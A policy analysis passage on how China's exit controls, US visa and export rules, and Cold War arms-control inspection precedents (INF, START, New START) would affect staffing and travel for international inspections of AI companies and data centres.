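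However, the department that wants the ban also decides whether there was a violation. An AI researcher could also commit a violation without realising it. Song and Guan advise technology companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. The older power in Article 12 also remains. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing, told Asia Times that many situations could endanger national security and that the new rules name only one of them. A clean record therefore protects a researcher from a ban on the technology ground in Article 4, but may not protect them from a ban on other grounds.

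Under Article 5, foreigners who lie in a visa application or at the border can be banned from entry for one to five years. Zhou notes that previously they typically just lost the visa. Foreigners with past penalties for certain border offences face bans of the same length. The article also requires officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners whom the government has placed on its countermeasures list, unreliable entity list or malicious entity list. CISTEC notes that the laws behind these sanctions lists already allowed entry bans.

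Under Article 6, an authority that bans someone from leaving must tell them in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to appeal. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and officials could probably invoke one of these exceptions in any AI case. A researcher might therefore learn of the ban only at the airport. Articles 7 and 10 require visa agents to register and prohibit them from unlawfully helping public officials or military personnel obtain foreign nationality or residence.

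Chinese officials objected to foreign reporting on these controls. The National Immigration Administration told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the rules would not affect normal tourism, family visits, study or business. China's internet regulator had posted a similar reassurance the week before, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Global Times added that Australia and the United States can also refuse passports on security grounds.

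The officials are probably right about ordinary travellers, but their reply does not cover the AI researchers who need approval. Song and Guan stress that the provisions create no new approval regime. The requirement that Bloomberg described must therefore have some other basis, and a researcher who has broken no rule may still need permission. It is unknown how often the authorities will use Article 4 against AI staff. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will find out only when there are cases.

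### Four people who would have to cross the border

If Beijing chose a Chinese researcher to inspect American data centres, it would have every reason to approve the trip quickly. An international inspectorate that recruited the same person directly would need approval from unnamed authorities using unpublished criteria. The 30-day deadline in the chemical weapons rules binds only host states, so China could leave the application undecided for months.

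A long posting would also involve the researcher's family. If the spouse and children need separate approval to leave, officials could let the researcher go but keep the family in China, and an inspector in that position could hardly be independent of Beijing.

Export rules would also apply to what an inspector says abroad. An inspector who asks a pointed question about a training log reveals something about how Chinese companies train models. Song and Guan advise companies to set clear limits, before technical staff travel, on what they may share. China's Regulations on Overseas Investment, in force since 1 July 2026, bar investors from moving controlled technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance, according to a columnist quoted by Asia Times. Those rules target companies building factories overseas, but inspectors would raise the same concern, so an agreement would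 have to exempt their work explicitly.

A Chinese engineer whom inspectors want to interview abroad would be in a much worse position. Inspectors would ask to hold the interview abroad so that the engineer could speak without a government representative in the room, as UN inspectors did with Iraqi scientists. But officials may ask why the engineer is travelling, and Article 3 requires a true answer. Telling the truth would reveal the interview to the government, while falsely claiming to be going on holiday would give officials a reason to refuse the trip. The inspectorate cannot solve this with a vague invitation letter, because it would be responsible for what the letter claims.

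The engineer could also face a travel ban after the interview. If the authorities decided that the answers were illegal and endangered national security, the ban could last up to three years from the engineer's return home. If they treated the answers as an unlicensed technology export, the ban would have no stated limit. Holding the interview by video would avoid the border controls, but the export rules would still apply. An agreement could require China to let named engineers travel, which would help with routine interviews but not with whistleblowers, whose safety depends on the government not knowing who they are.

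A foreign inspector whose employer is on a Chinese sanctions list would not automatically be barred from entry, because Article 5 applies to foreigners who are on a list themselves. It also applies to foreigners who are "subject to countermeasures or restrictive measures", which would let the government target individual employees. The inspector might also have trouble getting an invitation. Song and Guan advise Chinese companies to screen foreign visitors against the relevant lists, and a cautious company might decline to invite anyone who could cause a problem. An inspector who left the employer off the visa form would risk a ban of one to five years.

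China could remove this obstacle with one clause in the agreement, since its government draws up the lists. Without such a clause, the consequences would depend on the employer. The sending side could easily replace one inspector from a small listed company. But if a listed national laboratory supplied most of the technical staff, refusing its people would come close to refusing the inspection.

A Chinese citizen who already works for an international agency abroad needs no exit approval to go on mission from its headquarters, but the controls can apply when the person visits home. If the authorities regard some of the agency's work as illegal conduct that endangers China's interests, they can impose an exit ban on the day of return. Chinese officials also issue and renew the passport. The employee could not gain a second passport by taking another nationality. Song and Guan explain that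 China does not recognise dual nationality, so a citizen who has settled abroad and becomes, say, Swiss automatically loses Chinese nationality and needs a visa or visa-free entry to go home. An agency could reduce the pressure on its Chinese staff by keeping them off cases involving China, as the chemical weapons rules already do for challenge inspections.

### Whether the controls shrink the pool or let Beijing choose from it

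The controls seem to do the most damage by shrinking the pool of possible inspectors, because the researchers who understand frontier training best are the most likely to need approval to travel. Under the earlier staffing estimate, China would need 86 nominees to fill 60 expert posts inside companies if the host rejected 30 percent of them. If China also refused to release half of its candidates, it would have to start with 60 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5), or about 172, which is nearly a third of the 544 people named on the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi papers.

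The pool of potential Chinese inspectors could also shrink over time. Bloomberg's September report suggested that ambitious Chinese specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying at home and going abroad. Those who leave could work for an inspectorate without Beijing's permission, but they would know less about current practices at Chinese companies.

This arithmetic assumes that China would refuse its own nominees more or less at random, which is unlikely. A government that had signed an agreement would want capable people inspecting the Americans, and it could approve them quickly. Because officials can decide case by case, the approval requirement would mainly let the Chinese state choose the Chinese members of inspection teams. That is normal under an agreement between two countries, since each side usually sends its own people. Washington might suspect that some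 of them were intelligence officers, but it could reject them through designation.

China's exit controls would do little to stop Americans from inspecting China, since American inspectors need permission to enter the country and its sites. A shortage of Chinese inspectors would mostly limit what Beijing knew about American companies' activities. The controls would hurt the other side if an international inspectorate recruited its own staff and needed some whom Beijing did not choose. They would also hurt it in interviews, because the government is least willing to send the people inspectors most want to hear from. An agreement that relied on Chinese engineers speaking freely abroad would therefore be weak.

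Easy approval also depends on the whole government wanting the agreement. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments decide on technology bans, and their job is to keep knowledge in the country. If a diplomat promised that inspectors could travel, another ministry could still stop one of them. Even a willing government could change its mind during a dispute and slow down approvals without formally withdrawing. Negotiators could limit this by having each side clear a list of its own inspectors in advance for two years at a time, much as chemical weapons inspectors receive their visas before a site is chosen. A government that then stopped a listed inspector from leaving would be visibly breaking the agreement.

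## United States visa, access and export rules

A Chinese inspector with Beijing's permission to travel would still need Washington's permission under both immigration law, which determines who may enter the country, and export law, which determines what foreigners may see there. A willing US government could solve the visa problem fairly easily, because the State Department issues visas and can make exceptions. Export law is a harder obstacle, because an inspector may need an export licence to read chip designs even inside the United States.

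### Visas for officials, agency staff and everyone else

A Chinese official who came to inspect American data centres would probably travel on an A-2 visa, which covers people on government business. Staff of an international inspectorate would need a G-4 visa, which is only for employees of organisations that the president has designated by executive order. A new AI inspectorate would have to wait for that order, and a later president could revoke it. A private evaluator would qualify for neither visa and would have to apply for a business visa or, for a long stay at a research institute, an exchange visa.

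The type of visa matters most for people from countries under an American entry ban. President Trump restricted entry by nationals of 39 countries from 1 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded "Travel Ban" to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025). China is not one of them, so the ban would mainly matter for an international agency that recruits worldwide. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) names Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania among 15 countries newly under partial restrictions. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Expands Travel Ban to 36 Countries*, which counts the countries differently, lists A-2 and G-4 visas among the exceptions, so a Nigerian on the agency's staff could still come, but a Nigerian contractor on a business visa probably could not.

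Evaluators on exchange visas used to be able to stay as long as their programme lasted, but in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced fixed periods of admission for students, exchange visitors and journalists. The department said this would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that legal experts warned the change could harm the economy and innovation.

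Official status exempts visa applicants from most grounds for refusal, but not from those that matter most for AI. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, a consular officer can refuse an official whom the officer reasonably believes is coming to evade the laws on exporting technology. The Secretary of State can also exclude people whose entry would seriously harm American foreign policy. Consular officers can send the cases of applicants who work in sensitive fields to Washington for a technology-transfer review known as Visas Mantis. A 2020 proclamation, which President Biden kept in force, denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military.

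Every inspector would match the profile targeted by a technology-transfer review, since the job is to examine sensitive technology for a foreign government or agency. An agreement could solve this by authorising the examination in advance, because an inspector who looks only at what the US government has agreed to show is not evading export law.

### What the December 2025 cable covers

On 2 December 2025 the State Department sent all US missions a cable about visa applicants who had taken part in "censorship of Americans", a phrase from the cable's title as given in EIG Law's *Reports*. It told officers to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers were to check both applicants and accompanying family members for work in areas such as misinformation, content moderation,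 fact-checking, compliance and online safety. If they found evidence that an applicant had censored protected expression in the United States, or tried to, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

The policy applies to all visa applicants, with closer review for H-1B applicants, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. An inspector on an official visa is therefore not automatically exempt. Having worked in one of the listed areas is not supposed to be grounds for refusal without evidence of censorship. News reports do not mention AI evaluation among those areas, but many people qualified to audit an AI company have worked in areas they do mention, such as compliance or online safety. An evaluator who had tested whether a chatbot refuses to write election disinformation might have to persuade a consular officer that this was not censorship.

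Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. None of them was an AI evaluator, and nobody has publicly reported that an AI evaluator was refused a visa under the cable. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no evaluator has been refused, because visa records are confidential and rejected applicants may keep quiet. The campaign group Issue One has asked the government for records about the policy in *FOIA Request H-1B Visas* (2025).

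The government presents the policy as a defence of free speech. A State Department spokesperson told NPR that the United States does not support foreigners coming "to work as censors muzzling Americans", and noted that social media companies had locked the president's accounts, according to WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'*. Carrie DeCell of the Knight First Amendment Institute replied that the First Amendment protects the work the policy targets, and called the policy incoherent and unconstitutional. Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has worked on trust and safety at OpenAI, said that this work also protects children from abuse and people from fraud. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (2025) argues that the policy makes it easier for Russia, Iran and China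 to spread propaganda.

The government has little cause, even by its own reasoning, to refuse someone who comes to count chips and read logs. The cable is a greater risk to individual evaluators than to inspection as a whole, unless the evaluators come from an institute where nearly all staff have worked in online safety.

### Showing technology to a foreigner counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting the person look at equipment or documents that reveal the technology. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners for this purpose. The rule covers source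 code, which humans write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that machines run.

This rule treats people according to their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese engineer who has become a Swiss citizen counts as Swiss, while a Chinese citizen on the staff of an international agency may still count as Chinese. Two inspectors on the same team could therefore need different permissions to read the same file.

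Whether an inspector needs a licence depends on how the Commerce Department classifies the technology, on the inspector's country, and on whether the control applies to disclosures inside the United States. An inspector who counted racks and read serial numbers would learn almost no controlled technology, but one who opened a chip's design files or asked an engineer how to manufacture the chip could easily need a licence. Taking notes on the design back to Beijing would also be an ordinary export.

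Training code and model weights have less specific protection. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that Commerce removed the weights category in November 2026. Export law may therefore protect chip designs more strictly than the training methods that AI companies most fear losing. Companies protect these methods mainly through trade-secret law and by controlling who enters their buildings.

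The company showing the technology is the exporter, so it is liable for the penalties, which can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Its lawyers would probably keep inspectors away from anything doubtful until Commerce had authorised the disclosure in writing. The government's security concern is real. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But Ding was an employee with ordinary access, whereas an inspector would be escorted and sent by a known government or agency.

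The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out a Commerce Department licence exception that already authorises exports for international nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Convention. Commerce could add AI inspections to this exception without waiting for Congress. However, under the eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, the government can suspend or revoke permission to use an exception, so negotiators would want the agreement to say when it may do so.

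### Government laboratories and Americans in China

American AI companies employ many Chinese citizens, and no general law forbids this. Deemed-export rules can limit what those employees see. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, however, requires the Energy Department to keep citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the non-public areas of its nuclear weapons laboratories unless it grants a waiver. This would affect an AI agreement because the department also helps test whether AI models reveal nuclear secrets. A Chinese inspector could check that an AI company had run such a test, but would probably not be allowed to read the test questions or watch government scientists carry it out.

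The United States also restricts what its own citizens do for China. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants. An American inspector who counted the chips leaving a plant would not be helping to make them, but one who fixed a monitoring device that had interrupted production might be. The Commerce Department could settle the question by issuing a general authorisation for inspectors. American law has nothing like China's approval requirement for private AI researchers, but inspectors with security clearances would normally need their agency's approval for private foreign trips.

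### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Remote inspection would not require visas, but export law would still apply. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in another country. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Letting foreigners use software on an American server was also not an export, as long as they could not download it and did not receive source code or controlled technology.

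The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows this freedom. It requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the seller knows that they will go to a data centre providing a lot of computing power to certain customers. The rule covers customers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Officials decide applications case by case, and commercial recommendation systems are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

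The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres.

The government says Chinese companies could otherwise use this computing power to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects major effects on many industries, and thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments are open to challenge. It advises data centre operators to consider raising concerns before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

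As written, the rule would rarely affect remote inspection. It applies to chips abroad, since selling a chip to a data centre in Texas is not an export. An inspectorate headquartered in Geneva would not be a covered customer. A Chinese state testing institute might be, because the government's text refers to "companies" in some places and to an "entity" in others. Even for such an institute, questioning a model on 100 H100s would use only 13 percent of the threshold, but rerunning part of a large training run on 1,000 H100s would exceed it. If the company's own staff did the rerun and sent the institute only the result, they might still be providing computing power "for" the institute.

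Reading source code remotely is a bigger legal problem than querying a model. Commerce has not historically treated a model's answers to an evaluator in Beijing as an export of the software. But an evaluator who reads controlled source code through a screen-sharing link receives the code itself, so the company may need the same licence as if the evaluator were sitting in its office.

Commerce could also extend the rule's reasoning that remote use of a chip should face controls similar to those on shipping it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. The Treasury has taken part in the AI talks with China, so it would know what an exemption for inspectors had to cover.

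### What an official visa, a waiver or a treaty could change

| Rule | Official visa | Waiver or licence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ban on 39 countries | Exempts the holder | The government can admit individuals in the national interest | Could exempt contractors too |
| December 2025 cable | No automatic exemption | The usual waiver does not cover the foreign-policy ground, so the Secretary of State would have to hold back or withdraw the finding | Could rule out refusals based on past work in online safety |
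| Refusal for illegal technology transfer | No exemption | Homeland Security can waive it on the State Department's recommendation | Could make the inspector's work lawful in advance |
| Deemed exports | No exemption | Commerce can license the disclosure | Could require a standing exception |
| Remote-access rule | Irrelevant | Commerce can license the chips | Could exempt computing used for inspections |
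| Ban at nuclear weapons laboratories | No exemption | The Energy Department can grant a waiver | Would need that waiver or a new law |

A president could fix most of these problems by instructing departments, but the next president could reverse the instructions. A treaty with implementing legislation would last longer, though Congress could still override it with a later law. The legislation might also let the United States refuse some inspections. The law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such right. The government must generally get a warrant if a site's owner does not consent, so an AI company could make it go to court before foreign inspectors entered.

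The United States has sometimes refused entry to people it had a treaty duty to admit. Under the 1947 UN headquarters agreement, American authorities must not impede delegates and UN officials on their way to New York, whatever the relations between the governments. When Congress approved the agreement, it reserved the right to control foreigners' entry to the rest of the country, so an inspector could hardly use the agreement to reach an AI company in San Francisco.

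In September 2026 the Trump administration denied visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation for the second year in a row. It said the Palestinian Authority had kept pursuing Israel in international courts and paying prisoners' families, according to Newsday's *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General expressed deep regret, according to the Hindustan Times headline *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting* (2026). In *UNGA81/Palestine*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) urged Washington to reconsider in light of its obligations as host of the UN.

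Iranian state media reported that Washington had refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's team, including his communications staff, according to Jamaica Observer's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026). Uganda, which normally sends 30 to 50 officials, was down to five, according to Bociurkiw's *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (2026). In 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat could speak after Washington refused him a visa.

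The UN can work around US visa refusals in ways that inspectors mostly could not. Palestinian diplomats already accredited in New York could still attend, and resident inspectors would have a similar advantage over people applying for each visit, though the United States could still expel them. Abbas spoke by video in 2025, but inspectors counting chips by video would have to trust the person holding the camera. The UN can also move a meeting to Geneva, whereas inspectors would have to go to the data centre.

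Refusing visas to UN delegates also has few consequences for the United States, because the countries affected have no comparable meeting from which to exclude Americans. Under an agreement with China, the Chinese government could respond to a refused visa by refusing an American inspector the same week. The threat of such a response would probably protect inspectors better than the wording of a visa clause, as long as both governments still wanted the inspections. If either wanted to end the agreement, it could easily start with a dispute over a single visa.

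## American and Soviet inspectors, from the INF Treaty to the end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union took nearly thirty years to agree to admit each other's inspectors. Their first attempt failed in the early 1960s, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and could not settle on how many inspections to allow each year.

### Three inspections a year or seven

Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send people to inspect suspicious events. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Kennedy later complained in a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he had lowered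 his demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, while the Soviet Union had stayed at two or three. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

Officials looked for ways to close the gap. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner told Kennedy that 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and 35 percent in Kamchatka. Nearly three quarters of the ambiguous signals would therefore come from one remote corner of the country, and he thought a formula based on this could settle the number of inspections. In April 1963, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, the American and British ambassadors proposed a fixed total of inspections over seven years, believed to be 30, or an average of slightly more than four a year.

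Neither idea worked, probably because the dispute was political rather than seismological. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that three inspections and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The treaty the two countries signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors.

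Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid the problem the same way, by dropping any rule that needs inspectors and keeping one that satellites can check, such as a limit on building very large data centres. But the activities covered by the dropped rules could then continue, just as both countries kept testing underground under the 1963 treaty until the early 1990s.

### How the INF Treaty moved people

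Through the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union checked their missile agreements with national technical means, meaning their own satellites and other sensors, which they used without each other's permission. In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Gorbachev accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused. The treaty required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Its inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, governed every stage of an inspector's journey.

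Each side gave the other three lists of names no later than a day after the treaty took effect, one of aircrew, one of visiting inspectors and one of resident inspectors, who would live near a site. Each list was limited to 200 people, and inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. The other side had 20 days to object to a name. Within 30 days of receiving a list, it had to give everyone it had accepted a visa valid for at least 24 months. The Chemical Weapons Convention later copied most of this arrangement. A host could still remove an inspector who broke the rules, or who turned out to have a criminal record or to have been expelled from the host country before.

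Each country obtained a standing diplomatic clearance number, in effect a permanent permit for its inspection planes. The planes followed agreed air routes to fixed airports: Washington and San Francisco in the United States, Moscow and Irkutsk in the Soviet Union, and seven airports in the European countries where the two sides had based missiles. The inspecting side had to file a flight plan at least six hours before the plane left its last stop on the way to the host country, and the host had to approve it at least three hours before departure.

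At the airport, escorts from the host state examined the team's equipment while the inspectors watched, and impounded anything unrelated to the inspection. Equipment that stayed in the country went into a storeroom that opened only with keys from both sides. For most visits, the team leader named the site only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to get the team there.

A visiting team had at most ten members, two of whom had to speak the host's language. After a briefing of up to an hour, they had 24 hours to inspect, plus eight more if the escort agreed. The escort went everywhere with them and decided how they travelled. Inspectors could telephone their embassy and had diplomatic immunity, which also covered their papers. They finished a report on site within four hours, and both sides signed it.

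The rules also limited what inspectors could see. They could measure a missile but not look inside it. They could enter only buildings, containers and vehicles large enough to hide a missile or another item the treaty covered. The escort took the photographs with the inspectors' cameras, and each side kept a print.

The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) for this work. It employed both the inspectors who went abroad and the escorts for the Soviet teams, so the Americans who decided how to treat Soviet inspectors had colleagues whom the Soviets would host the following week.

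### Living at the factory gate

Visits could not show whether a factory was still making banned missiles, so each side also stationed up to 30 resident inspectors outside one plant in the other country. In June 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II missile (Lifflander 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). The Americans went to Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that had been closed to foreigners, to watch the plant that had built the Soviet SS-20s.

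The resident inspectors worked at the exits. They could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant and look inside containers large enough to hold a banned missile. If the host declared that containers held permitted missiles of similar size, the inspectors could open them only eight times a year. They could install scales, sensors and imaging equipment at the gate and patrol the perimeter. With the escort's permission, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure.

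These inspectors are the closest precedents for the resident auditors whom Choussat and Khoja want to place in AI companies, but their job was much easier. A missile has to leave the factory by truck or train, while a finished AI model can leave a company over a network cable, and the forbidden activity may happen entirely inside the building. Monitoring the gates suits chip factories and data centres better, because somebody has to physically carry the chips out.

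The protocol's size limits would be harder to apply to AI chips. Inspectors could not enter rooms too small to hold a missile, so the host could keep most of a site private without negotiating access to each room. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, so a rule that let inspectors into any space big enough to hide one would cover nearly every cupboard. Negotiators could set the limit at something larger, such as a full rack with its cooling and power supply, but they would have to accept that inspectors would miss loose chips.

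### Why both sides issued the visas

The INF rules gave each country the same inspection rights. According to the State Department's International Information Programs, each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Including visits to check the initial declarations and to watch missiles being destroyed, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540. The Americans made more visits mainly because the Soviet Union had about twice as many missiles to destroy.

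Both governments had a practical reason to issue visas. Each constantly sent inspectors to the other's country, so if Moscow held up an American inspector's papers, it could expect similar delays for its own inspectors within days.

The INF experience also suggests that China's exit controls would not keep it from sending inspectors it chose. The Soviet Union let hardly any of its citizens travel freely to the West, and people with military knowledge were among the most restricted, yet it sent 30 people to live in Utah. The United States did not need them to be independent of their government, because their job was to reassure the Soviet government.

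The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the treaty stayed in force. When the United States left it in 2019, after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, there had been no INF inspections for 18 years.

### What START changed

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) applied the same system to long-range weapons, which both governments guarded more closely. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (FAS) let each side list up to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors, its term for resident inspectors. Each side had to issue visas within 25 days of the treaty taking effect, or within 30 days of a change to a list, and the visas again had to last at least two years. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before most teams landed, and usually named the site between four and 48 hours after the expected arrival.

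START also made it much harder for a host country to refuse visiting inspectors. The host could reject one only if that person was under indictment in the country, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled. It could still reject a monitor for any reason, which makes sense because a monitor may live near a sensitive plant for months and get to know its staff, while a visiting inspector sees one base for a day or so with an escort.

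An AI agreement could copy this distinction. For short visits, the START rule would stop the United States from refusing a Chinese evaluator over past work in online safety, and China from refusing an American whose employer was on a sanctions list. Auditors stationed inside AI companies would resemble monitors, and a host would insist on more freedom to refuse them. The earlier staffing estimates, which assume the host rejects 30 percent of nominees, therefore matter much more for resident auditors than for inspectors who count chips.

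### New START's 18 visits a year

New START, which succeeded START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the 18 gave as much information. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and combined checks that had previously needed two visits. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, which covered non-deployed weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that START inspectors had more than twice as many facilities to check.

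In a Type One inspection at a missile base, the host declared how many warheads sat on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host let them see and count its warheads, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Each country could inspect at most ten missiles a year this way. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in five, ten random picks would have had a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent, chance of catching at least one. If only one missile in fifty had carried extra warheads, the chance would have been 18 percent. Inspections could therefore deter large-scale cheating but would often miss small-scale cheating.

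Both countries valued the visits. Each used all 18 in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counted 328 inspections by both sides from February 2011 until they stopped in the spring of 2020. The combined limit of 36 a year comes to 324 over nine years, so the two sides must have used nearly every visit they were allowed, including in the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

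### How the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. A year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that exchanged data and national technical means, such as satellites, were still providing adequate verification. The two countries extended the treaty until February 2026. They planned to restart inspections on 1 November 2021, but the State Department suggested two weeks after that date that inspections had not resumed, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group.

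After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian planes and restricted visas. That summer Washington told Moscow it wanted to inspect a site within days. On 8 August Russia barred American inspectors from its sites. Its foreign ministry complained that normal flights to the United States had stopped and that America's allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, while American inspectors faced no similar obstacles, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov also mentioned visa difficulties, but in a statement quoted by News 9 (2022) he said the American notice had been the "trigger" and looked like an "open provocation".

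According to the Arms Control Association, U.S. State Department spokesperson Ned Price replied that sanctions did not stop Russian inspectors from doing their work. The department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) states that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their planes had workable routes, and that they could also take commercial flights.

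In late November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, and Ryabkov gave the war in Ukraine as one reason. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms-control talks, but he made no demands about visas or flights.

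Washington responded in June by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refusing pending applications and cancelling their planes' clearance numbers (U.S. State Department, *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty*, 2023). It offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again. Russia did not, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

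### Whether travel was the cause or the pretext

Russia had a real grievance. INF and START had settled the airports, routes and visas for travel between the parties, but New START's inspectors still had to fly over countries that had not signed it, and those countries could close their airspace. The pending applications that Washington refused in 2023 also show that some Russian inspectors lacked visas. One-sided inspections would have broken the principle of reciprocity on which the system rested.

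Most of the evidence still suggests that Russia used travel as a pretext. The United States said it had been ready to host inspectors since June 2022. Russia could easily have tested this by announcing a visit, but its last notice of one dates from 25 February 2020, two years before the invasion. Washington had also issued most of the visas, since it later revoked them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* noted that governments could make exceptions to flight and visa restrictions for treaty work, and found the sudden prospect of American inspectors a more convincing explanation. Much of this evidence comes from the American government, which had an interest in blaming Moscow, but Putin's conditions for returning support the same conclusion.

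The main obstacle was therefore Russia's unwillingness to admit inspectors, not travel. Even if Europe had reopened its airspace in August 2022, Russia would probably still have kept American inspectors out of its nuclear bases while it was fighting a country that America was arming. Russia had also lost interest in inspecting the United States, so the threat of losing visas had little effect.

The United States lost less information than one might expect when the visits stopped. In its report covering 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites could still rule out a large violation, but counting individual warheads required inspectors at the base. By then Russia had also stopped sending data, which made the remaining checks harder.

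### What has replaced New START

Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not talking at all. Washington had turned down Moscow's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

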